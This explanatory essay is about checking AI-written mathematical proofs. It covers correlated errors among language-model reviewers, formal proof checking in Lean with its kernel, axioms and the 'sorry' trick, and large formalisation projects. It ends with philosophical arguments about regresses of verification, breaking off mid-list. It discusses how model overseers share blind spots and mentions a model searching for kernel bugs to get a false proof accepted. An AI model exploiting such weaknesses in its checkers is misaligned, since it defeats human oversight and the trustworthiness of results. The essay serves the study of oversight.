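Suppose half of the 200 wrong answers contain a slip in calculation and the other half a gap in the argument. Ann reads for logic and misses 35% of the slips but only 5% of the gaps. Ben redoes the calculations and misses 5% of the slips but 35% of the gaps. Each still misses 20% overall. If they work separately, 1.75% of the wrong answers, or 3.5 out of 200, get past both of them. Two checkers with the same overall miss rate whose errors were independent would let through 8, and two checkers who both work like Ann would let through 12.5.

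Littlewood and Miller show that different decisions during development make different behaviour likely, but the benefit is not guaranteed. It depends on which errors each method misses, which is an empirical question.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

A developer who wants varied checkers can easily use models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how different such models are, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. The collection from the website Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the one from Stanford's HELM project had 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, the paper reports how often they chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

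A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice. Agreement was above the random rate for every pair of models on the Hugging Face questions and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

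Pairs of models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. In the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong. This rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate, whereas coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of their shared errors, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

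These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. More accurate models make fewer errors, so a panel of them may still let through fewer wrong answers in total. But the agreement shows that when such a panel does fail, its members are less likely to reveal the error by disagreeing.

A judge that answers each question itself and accepts any answer matching its own will accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. With an agreement rate of 60%, it would accept about 60% of the wrong answers on the questions it gets wrong. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often those from its own company most of all. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A reviewer model that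 reads a written argument has more information than such a judge, so the 60% isn't an estimate of the reviewer's miss rate.

In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) built a measure of model similarity that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities a model gives to each option as well as its final choice. According to Kim and colleagues, the paper found a similar bias, called affinity bias, in which model judges favour models like themselves, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

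Repeated runs of a single model are the least independent kind of check. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, picked nine multiple-choice problems at random and removed the passage that each was about, so that GPT-4o often had to guess. He then gave the model each problem 1,200 times, shuffling the order of the options. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so a majority vote over those runs would have been almost unanimous for a wrong answer.

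### Tempting options and faulty answer keys

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging whether two models share errors. Exam writers design wrong options to catch common mistakes, so two people who have never met may both choose the answer that comes from forgetting a minus sign. Two models can agree on a wrong answer for the same reason, without having anything special in common.

Tieman and Markou (September 2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline to study 38 models, including GPT-5.6. For each pair, they calculated how often the two would give the same wrong answer, given their error rates and how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. They counted only agreement above that rate.

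They also tried to predict which pairs would fail together without looking at where the models came from. Each model wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and Tieman and Markou compared the responses with a file compressor. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. With C for compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

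[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts that each compress to 100 bytes have a distance of 0.2 if they compress to 120 bytes together, and 0.9 if they compress to 190. Some of this distance only reflects which characters a model uses most. To remove that part, the researchers shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances could predict.

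The remaining differences in writing predicted joint failures on ten other sets of questions. Pairs of models that differed more in this way tended to fail together less, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten sets, but clearly so on only four. Agreement on wrong answers beyond the baseline was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Differences in the meaning of the models' responses had almost no effect.

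Tempting options don't explain all of the agreement, since even the most different pairs stayed above the stricter baseline. The correlation is modest and depends heavily on the shuffling step. Before that step, pairs whose writing differed more failed together slightly more often. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing models this way would improve a panel.

An error that every model tends to make has a high θ, and it gets past a panel whether the cause is shared training data or a misleading question. Someone relying on the panel might not care which it is, but the cause affects the remedy. If the models share training data, that is a reason to look for a model with a different history. A misleading question will probably mislead that model too, so a different way of checking is more likely to help.

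When models agree on an answer marked wrong, they may be right and the answer key faulty. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. In six of those seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct, so near-unanimity on these questions was good evidence that the models were right. Bradley regards such cases as exceptional, and in general the models' wrong answers were far more alike than chance would predict.

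Bad keys could also contribute to the finding that more accurate models agree more. Suppose that 3% of the keys in a test are wrong, and that two models both know the true answers to those questions. If the test marks both models wrong on 40% of all questions, bad keys account for under a tenth of their joint errors. If it marks both wrong on only 6%, bad keys account for half, and the models agree perfectly on those questions. The more accurate pair would then appear to share more errors even if its real mistakes were no more alike. Kim and colleagues saw the same trend in ratings of job applicants, but the reference there was human judgement, which they call subjective. Comparing agreement with random guessing can't show whether the trend comes from flawed reference answers or from more similar mistakes, so the trend is less secure than the finding that models share errors at all.

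### Making checkers differ

Littlewood and colleagues distinguish between differences in how systems are built, in what is built, and in when it fails. Only differences in when systems fail protect anyone, and the other two kinds don't reliably produce them. Buying models from different companies doesn't reliably produce them either, as the pair from Google and Writer shows. Closely related models can also make very different errors. In Bradley's comparison, one version of Meta's Llama 3 made errors unlike those of any other model, including its base model and its successor. He suggests that it might be the best partner for any of the others.

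Changing the input is easier than changing the checker. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Ammann and Knight with programs from the interceptor study. When an input made a program fail, they ran the program again on a slightly different input. It failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. With a reviewer model, one could reword the problem or rename the variables. That should help if the mistake depends on the wording, but do little if the model has a settled misconception. Shuffling the answer options did not change which wrong answers GPT-4o chose most often.

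Giving checkers different information and tools reduces shared errors further. Aircraft designers estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles, so a condition that causes an error in one may not affect the others. Similarly, one checker might read an argument, another might solve the problem without seeing the argument, and a program might test the claim on small cases. The program that Elimelech and colleagues built to evaluate equations numerically usefully complements a reviewer model because convincing prose can't make a false equation pass its test.

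All of these checkers may still start from the same statement of the problem. When 50 of the Erdős solutions answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, extra checkers working from the same wording would have had little reason to object. Engineers face the same problem. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against writing several versions of the software for its 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which was an important way to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use several versions on its A320, A330 and A340 families.

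A checker that makes different errors from the existing one can still be the better choice even if it misses more errors overall. Suppose Ann already reads every answer, and two candidates could join her. One misses 20% of all errors but 56% of those that Ann misses, like Ben in the example with invisible errors. The other misses 40% of all errors but only 20% of those that Ann misses. Ann and the first candidate would together miss 11% of wrong answers, while Ann and the second would miss only 4%. Choosing between the candidates by their separate scores would therefore pick the wrong one.

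### Measuring dependence

Measuring shared errors directly requires a set of arguments already known to be faulty. Each checker reads all of them, and the experimenter counts how many each checker misses and how many they all miss. Suppose two checkers each miss 40 arguments out of 200. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 8 of the same arguments. If they both miss 22, the second checker misses 55% of what the first missed, and that is the rate to use in estimating what the pair lets through. The same method works for larger panels.

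If the checkers choose among several answers, the experimenter also has to allow for agreement by chance. Tieman and Markou use the formula

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

which is 0 when two models agree on wrong answers only as often as expected, and 1 when they agree as much as they possibly could. The choice of expected agreement matters a great deal. A baseline of random guessing counts every popular wrong option as evidence of dependence. Their stricter one removes the average pull of such options, and so leaves out part of what makes a whole panel fail together.

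Measuring a very low miss rate directly takes many test cases. If checkers erred independently, one could measure each checker's miss rate on a few hundred arguments and multiply the rates. Otherwise, one has to test the panel as a whole. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, a tester must see about 4,600 uses in a row without a failure. For once in 10,000, the number is 46,000. To show that a panel misses no more than one faulty argument in 1,000, a tester would need it to reject about 4,600 in a row, all known to be faulty and similar to those the panel will meet in practice.

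Measuring shared errors also requires knowing which arguments are faulty, and that knowledge comes from another checker. Knight and Leveson compared their 27 programs with a 28th that had passed several million tests, and admitted that all 28 might share a fault. Their counts would not have included such a fault, so if one existed, the true dependence was greater than they measured.

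## The case for formal proof checking

Reviewers can share blind spots, and measuring them requires a more trusted checker. Advocates of formal proof checking propose using the kernel of a proof assistant, which gives the same result whether a leading mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. Readers don't need to trust the author, but they do need to trust the kernel and its axioms and understand the statement being proved.

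### How a kernel checks a proof

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq use the Curry–Howard correspondence, which relates propositions to types and proofs to programs, as The Indian Express explains. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. If a function takes a number, the type checker rejects a program that gives it text. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a term. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

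A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every whole number has some property is a function that takes a whole number and returns a proof that that number has the property.

Take some number n, and let A be "n is divisible by 4" and B be "n is even". Deriving B from A and "A implies B" takes one line of Lean:

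```
theorem tiny (A B : Prop) (a : A) (h : A → B) : B := h a
```

The brackets hold what the author may assume: two propositions, a proof `a` of A, and a proof `h` of "A implies B". The claim, B, follows the last single colon. The proof is `h a`, which applies the function `h` to `a`. The kernel checks it like this:

1. It looks up `h` and finds the type A → B.
2. It looks up `a` and finds the type A.
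3. It applies its rule for functions: if f has type X → Y and x has type X, then f x has type Y. The rule requires the type of `a` to match the input of `h`. Both are A, so `h a` has type B.
4. It compares that type with the claim. They match, and the kernel accepts the proof.

Now suppose a model argues backwards. It assumes a proof `b` of B and the same `h`, claims A, and offers `h b` as the proof. The kernel stops at the third step because `h` takes a proof of A and `b` is a proof of B. The model's claim would be wrong for n = 6, which is even but not divisible by 4, but the kernel rejects the step without using that counterexample or the meanings of A and B. It also rejects an appeal to a well-known theorem unless the author supplies a term that proves the theorem.

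People rarely write long terms by hand. They write shorter instructions, which other software expands into a complete term. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* contrasts this enormous, extensible software with the small kernel that checks its output. According to a June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers, one of Lean's automatic tools, `grind`, combines several search methods to find a proof, but its output is an ordinary term that goes to the kernel like any other. A bug in `grind` could stop it from finding a proof but could not make a bad proof valid, because the kernel would still have to accept the term. The same applies to errors made by a language model that writes Lean.

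Some proof assistants get the same protection by restricting how theorems are created. In HOL Light, whose kernel is only about 400 lines long, a theorem is a special kind of object that only the kernel's functions can create. Other code can search for a proof by any method, but it can obtain a theorem only by having the kernel apply one of its rules.

### What a reader has to trust

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work in 1967 on Automath, an early language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. The de Bruijn criterion, which later researchers named after him, requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a simple, independent program can check. Someone who distrusts the assistant can then write their own checker and run the proof through it.

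Lean has several kernels, the programs that check its proofs. The developers' presentation lists a reference kernel written in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. A public website hosts these and others, and anyone can submit a new one. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and developers can use that proof to find it.

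Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for some caution, because the people who write separate kernels all start from the same rules, as the programmers in the experiment started from the same specification. But a kernel is much better suited to this method than a general reviewer. Its rules are exact and it is short enough for one person to read in full, so when two kernels give different results, people can usually establish which is wrong.

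The rules also need starting points. Lean's mathematical library uses three standard axioms:

- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- If a type has at least one member, a proof may pick one.
- A proof may treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.

An author can add axioms to Lean's standard ones, including a false one such as 0 = 1, from which any statement follows. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step, which Lean then treats as an axiom. A built-in command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reader who runs it can detect both tricks. The reader still has to accept the standard axioms, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system like Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

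### How this differs from asking a reviewer model

Confident prose or a familiar-looking argument can sway a reviewer model. A proof checker's kernel ignores prose, including comments in the file, and applies the same rules to every term. The check therefore doesn't depend on the model that wrote the proof being careful or honest.

This makes it safer to let a model retry. In the earlier example, where a model was right 1% of the time, 83% of accepted answers were wrong. If a kernel accepted one in every million invalid proofs, about one accepted proof in 10,000 would be invalid under the same conditions. The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one, and it assumes that the model isn't searching for a bug in the kernel. Still, the example explains why a developer with a proof assistant can let a model guess thousands of times. Bernstein (2026)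 observes that people with enough confidence in proof-checking software are happy to let language models write proofs. His example is a model's translation of textbook proofs into HOL Light, a proof assistant that has been through particularly intense audits.

Formal proof checking has a very high false alarm rate if the "reasoning" is the argument a mathematician would put in a paper, because the kernel rejects any argument that leaves out a step, however obvious. This strictness makes acceptance strong evidence that a proof is correct, but rejection is only weak evidence that the underlying reasoning is wrong, since a rejected proof may contain a good idea that somebody translated badly.

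If a proof checker accepts a formal proof, the proof is sound and the formal statement follows from the axioms. Acceptance is not evidence that the system that wrote the proof is reliable, because a model that fails 999 times and succeeds once produces the same accepted file as a model that succeeds on its first attempt.

### The Kepler conjecture

A famous case for formal checking began with a question about cannonballs. Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* recounts that Sir Walter Raleigh asked his mathematical assistant, Thomas Harriot, how many there were in a stack. Harriot then wondered which way of stacking was the tightest and asked the astronomer Johannes Kepler. In 1611, Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid grocers use for oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%, but he could not prove it.

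Thomas Hales took up the problem as an evening hobby. He hoped for a conventional proof, but in 1994 he began a computer-based one. He planned to reduce the infinitely many arrangements to a finite list of cases and have a computer show that none is denser than Kepler's. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof, which consisted of hundreds of pages of mathematics and a large body of code and calculations.

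The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to twelve referees. After four years, Xataka reports, they said they were 99% certain that it was correct but could not certify all of it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would not be able to certify it in future either. They had found no fatal error, but even as specialists they had no practical way to remove the remaining doubt, much of which concerned calculations too numerous for anyone to follow. The journal published the paper in 2005.

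By then, Hales had decided to have a computer check the whole proof. In January 2003 he announced the Flyspeck project to write it out in a form that a proof assistant could check. The project finished in August 2014. According to figures from Hales quoted in The Indian Express, the work took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines.

Hales's original programs computed bounds on density, and the referees had to trust that the code was right. In Flyspeck's formal proof, each bound is itself a theorem, and a kernel checked the steps leading to it. Checking the hardest group of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, Hales and his collaborators also published corrections to the original text, none of which invalidated the theorem.

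Hales's team carried out Flyspeck in two systems, HOL Light and Isabelle, as a reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes in correcting the blog for listing it among Lean projects. The team proved one component, a classification of certain graphs, in Isabelle and brought it into HOL Light as an assumption. People therefore had to confirm that the two versions of that statement matched, which is a far smaller job than the review that exhausted the referees.

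### The liquid tensor experiment

Unlike Hales, who wanted to convince other people, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at the University of Bonn, wanted to convince himself that his proof was correct. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* describes how he worked it out over five days in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. The theorem was central to his project with Dustin Clausen to rebuild part of the foundations of topology. He thought it might be his most important, but the argument had so many interacting parts that he couldn't be sure he hadn't missed something.

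On 5 December 2020 Scholze publicly challenged the Lean community to check the proof. Johan Commelin wrote the target statement in Lean, then divided the proof into smaller statements for volunteers. About a dozen mathematicians contributed, including Bhavik Mehta, who spent a week on a single lemma from his own area. On 29 May 2021 Lean accepted the part that Scholze doubted most, and the team completed the full theorem in July 2022.

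The team found only minor things to correct. According to the developers' presentation, Lean kept track of what each piece still needed, which let the team simplify the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze described the program as an assistant for getting through "the thick jungle that this proof is".

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read its proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, rather than because someone has derived it from axioms. This process tends to expose errors. They were attacking program verification, the attempt to prove that software meets its specification. They expected that nobody would discuss or build on such proofs, which are long and tedious,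 so a user would be left with a computer's one-word verdict. The verifying program might also have bugs, and the specification of a real system could be as hard to get right as the system.

One of their examples shows how the social process can stall. American and Japanese topologists had announced contradictory results about the same object. The two groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though both had every reason to look for one. Opinion shifted toward the Americans after a third group produced a proof supporting the American result. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis took this as a picture of how mathematics really works, and perhaps it is, but formal proof would also end this sort of dispute. If the two groups had written their contradictory claims in one consistent system, a correct kernel could have accepted a proof of at most one of them.

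Hales's referees faced much the same limit. It also affects ordinary research. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* points out that nobody can personally verify every result they use. Mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust, which puts an unknown author with a correct proof at a disadvantage. Formal checking lets strangers work together because nobody has to judge a contributor's competence before using a lemma that the kernel has accepted.

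The prediction that nobody would build on formal proofs has not held up well. Lean's community library, Mathlib, has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, and newer proofs use them constantly. People read the library, argue about its definitions and rewrite its proofs, which is close to the process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. Defenders can also argue that formal checking lets people focus their reading where it is most useful. A community that can't read every proof can still read one kernel, a short list of axioms and the statement of each theorem it cares about. Fixing a bug in the kernel then benefits every later proof.

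The objection is much stronger as a claim about understanding. Terence Tao told a Stanford symposium that the measure of a proof should be "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions" (*Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, The Stanford Daily, 2026). Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, asked The Indian Express whether a theorem that nobody can understand counts as proven. Defenders of formal proof mostly concede Tao's point. Alex Kontorovich, who sits on an advisory board for Lean's developers, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, a correct but uninteresting result.

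That concession does not refute the claim about correctness. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, imagines AI systems whose solutions come with formal proofs, "so there is no serious doubt about their correctness". Some researchers already act on this view. Computational Complexity reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow, held back one of his results in September 2026 because the Lean check had not finished.

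### What it costs to formalise a proof

For decades the most practical objection to formal proof checking was how much work it took. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week of full-time work. Research papers are denser than textbooks, and they cite results that nobody has formalised.

By 2026 language models were doing most of this work on some projects. The largest example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question had exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. In August 2026 a team of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The proof has about 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate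 theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

This is the company's own account of the process, but other people can check the result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the code himself. He also ran comparator, a tool that checks that a proof establishes the intended formal statement and uses only permitted axioms. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof passed. He was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, so for him the news was what machines can now formalise.

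Buzzard's project has £1 million over five years, but comparing that with the agents' 11 days is misleading in both directions. His grant promised only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s, whereas the agents proved everything. But he is formalising a more modern proof, contributing reusable material to Mathlib and writing a guide for human readers. The agents also started from Mathlib and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human one. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than he did. The company reports about six billion output tokens (the units in which models produce text) but no price. At an illustrative $25 per million, that comes to $150,000, excluding the text the agents read and the staff's time.

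OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside its 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalise as a textbook page. At 40 hours per textbook page, formalising the paper by hand would have taken 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours. Cook says that OpenAI took 17 hours, and concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude. However, the factor of 20 is a guess, and 17 hours is a measure of time, not cost. A reader of Cook's blog puts the computing bill at $1–2 million, or roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's pay. On that equally rough figure, the saving is about 13-fold.

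Smaller projects better show what researchers with ordinary budgets can do. Anthropic says that agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which concerns writing large odd numbers as sums of three primes. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used AI to help verify a safety checker for Move, a programming language for financial contracts. It took him 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though he had to supply the new proof strategies himself.

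Machine-written proofs also tend to be long. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human original. Around 2000, Wiedijk measured it at roughly four, but a reader of Computational Complexity reports factors of around 1,000 for three recent AI-assisted proofs about the theory of computation. On a machine with 96 processor cores, the Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the proof is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib.

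Hales, whose own proof took 20 work-years to formalise, wrote in October 2026 that automatic formalisation had become "a practical reality". It is not yet routine, even for the companies that do it best. OpenAI's October release had 719 results left after the three withdrawals, and 300 of them (about 42%) had Lean proofs. Buzzard told the Stanford symposium that much mathematics is still missing from the formal libraries, so a model may have to write the definitions before it can state the theorem. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said at the same event that people will still have to check whether those definitions capture what a paper means.

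## The case that no check can justify trust in a method

Trusting a proof that Lean's kernel accepts still requires trusting the kernel, the axioms and whoever read the formal statement. People can check each of these too, but only by relying on something else. Some philosophers conclude that no check can fully justify trust in a way of reasoning. The argument is about 1,800 years old, and it applies to human reasoning as much as to a machine's.

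### The problem of the criterion

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic writing around AD 200, asked how anyone could settle a dispute about what is true. The parties need a criterion that separates true beliefs from false ones. But they also disagree about the criterion, and to choose the right one they must already know some of the truths it should pick out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* restates this problem of the criterion for sources of belief, such as eyesight, memory and reasoning:

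1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true.

Using a second source to test the first doesn't help, because the same two conditions apply to the second.

Developers face this problem when they measure a reviewer model's miss rate. They rely on mathematicians to mark which proofs are faulty, but mathematicians also miss some faults. The developers can have other mathematicians check the marks, but those mathematicians need checking too, which starts a regress. They can check the marks against the model's verdicts, but this is circular, because the marks are supposed to test the verdicts. Or they can accept the marks without further argument, as most developers do.

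The philosopher Roderick Chisholm put the problem as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know something? Particularists answer the first question first. They start from cases that nobody seriously doubts, such as 83 × 97 = 8,051, and judge methods by how well they handle those cases. Methodists start from a rule, such as accepting whatever follows from certain axioms, and use it to decide the cases. Sceptics say that neither question can come first, so we can't answer either. An advocate of proof assistants sounds like a methodist, but mathematicians chose their axioms partly because the axioms give the right results in familiar cases.

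### Hume's endless checks

Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), turned the regress into an argument about probability. He argued that the rules of mathematics are certain but people apply them fallibly, so we should judge any proof partly by how often our reasoning has gone wrong. He observed that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, more so when his friends approve it, and most of all when scholars generally accept it. He added that merchants don't rely on an accountant's skill alone and structure their accounts so that errors show up.

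Hume argued that even short calculations are only probable. He reasoned that any long sum is a series of additions of two numbers, so it would be certain if each addition were certain. But nobody claims that a very long sum is certain, and there is no exact length at which sums stop being certain.

So far this is hard to dispute, but Hume then makes a more ambitious argument. Having judged how likely a conclusion is, I should allow for the chance that my judgement is poor. My estimate of that chance is another judgement, which may also be poor, and so on without end. Hume held that every new doubt weakens the original belief, however slightly, until nothing remains of it.

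If each doubt multiplies the probability by 0.99, a belief that starts out certain falls to 37% after a hundred doubts and below 1% after 500. DeepSeekMath-V2 describes the first few steps in a chain of checks open to such doubts, with one model trained to check another's reviews.

Hume didn't expect anyone to stop believing things. He wrote that nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe, and that by the third or fourth reflection the mind is straining and the doubts lose their force. He also rejected the popular reply that an argument against reason defeats itself because it must rely on reason. As the sceptical argument weakens our trust in reason, it also weakens its own support, but this doesn't restore the trust we lost. His psychological explanation of why belief survives doesn't establish that the surviving belief is justified.

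### Why the doubts need not add up

Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, trace the difficulty to the fact that reflecting on our reasoning is itself reasoning. They argue that telling whether this leads to scepticism at all requires close attention to details such as the multiplication.

Suppose that Ann has accepted a proof, and that she was probably alert when she read it. Let A be "the proof is sound" and B be "Ann was alert". Then

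P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. Say the proof is 99% likely to be sound if she was alert and 60% likely if she wasn't, and that there is a 90% chance that she was. The result is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 95.1%. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.9 gives only 89.1%, because it leaves out the cases in which Ann was tired and the proof was sound anyway. Repeated multiplication makes the same omission at every step. It treats a mistake anywhere in the chain as if it made the conclusion false.

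An estimate can also be as likely to be too high as too low. If I put a checker's miss rate at 20% but think it could equally well be 10% or 30%, the chance that it misses the next error is still 20%. The doubt matters more when I use the rate twice. If two such checkers share the unknown rate and are otherwise independent, the chance that both miss an error is the average of 1% and 9%, which is 5%, rather than the 4% I would get by squaring 20%. Eckhardt and Lee's result about shared errors works the same way, with differences in difficulty in place of uncertainty about the rate.

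A claim can have a definite probability even when the doubts about it form an endless chain. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, discuss the old objection that if every claim is only probable, so is the claim that it is probable, and therefore nobody can arrive at a figure. Atkinson and Peijnenburg, in *A Consistent Set of Infinite-Order Probabilities*, answer this objection with a regress of higher-order probabilities whose values converge. They show that the regress is consistent by modelling it with machines that make coins.

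The simplest case has a chain of propositions, each supported by the next. Each is true with probability α if the next one is true, and with probability β if it is false. If pₙ is the probability of the nth proposition, then

pₙ = β + (α − β)pₙ₊₁

With α = 0.99 and β = 0.04, any change in the probability of one proposition changes the one before it by only 95% as much. Over a long chain, the far end stops mattering:

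| Propositions in the chain | Probability of the first if the last is 90% likely | Probability of the first if the last is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.0% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 79.6% |

In an endless chain, the first proposition has a probability of β / (1 − α + β), which is 80% here. Hume's extinction is the special case in which β is zero, so a false link always makes the previous one false. Most chains depend less and less on the far end as they get longer, until its influence disappears. The exceptions are chains in which each link comes close to determining whether the previous one is true, and the links approach this quickly enough that the far end keeps some influence however long the chain gets.

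Peijnenburg and Atkinson conclude that something in Hume's argument does shrink to nothing, but not what many readers think he meant. In the table's chain, the chance that all hundred propositions are true behaves this way. If the last proposition is 90% likely, that chance is 0.9 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 33%, and it keeps falling as the chain grows, while the probability of the first proposition stays at about 80%. Hume's arithmetic is therefore a much greater worry for someone who needs every check in a long series to be right than for someone who only needs the answer to be right.

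But the mathematics doesn't supply the values of α and β. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that the result is compatible with foundationalism, the view that justification must start from something that needs no further support. An endless chain can determine a probability if we already have good reason to believe the figures for each link. For AI checkers, those figures are error rates, which someone has to measure with a method they trust.

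### The driver and the fuel gauge

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect a track record, but this relies on perception to judge which beliefs were true. Suppose you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I look, see one, and count your belief as true. After many such cases, I find that 97% of the beliefs were true and conclude that perception is reliable, though I used perception to check each one. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Neither does an instrument that reads the photograph, because somebody has to look at the instrument.

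Alston calls this kind of argument epistemically circular because we have to rely on a source of belief to get the premises of an argument that the same source is reliable. It differs from an ordinary circular argument in that the conclusion is not one of the premises. Alston thought it plausible that no argument for the reliability of perception, memory or reasoning could avoid this problem. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared such attempts to trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

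Jonathan Vogel (2000) gave the best-known example. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has never found out whether it is. She looks at it and believes what it indicates. Then she reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.

She does this for weeks, when the tank is full, half-full and nearly empty, without ever looking inside it. She counts the gauge as correct every time and concludes that it is reliable.

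Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about whether her gauge is reliable, but it is hard to say which step in her reasoning was wrong. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that theory, her belief about what the gauge reads is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and her belief about how much fuel is in the tank is justified because the gauge is reliable. She then concludes that the gauge is reliable by ordinary inference from those beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

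Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the problem affects not just reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Requiring them to know that first would stop Roxanne from bootstrapping, but it would also bring back the problem of the criterion. James Van Cleve (2003) accepted that a theory must either allow bootstrapping or be open to scepticism.

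### A test that could not have failed

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, locates the fault in the investigation as a whole. Before Roxanne starts, she knows that whatever the needle does, she will record a match. If the gauge is good, her method supposedly justifies her in believing so. If it is bad, nothing she records will count against it. Titelbaum calls this a no-lose investigation, and defines it by three conditions:

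- The person isn't justified in believing the claim beforehand.
- The person knows that the investigation won't justify believing that the claim is false.
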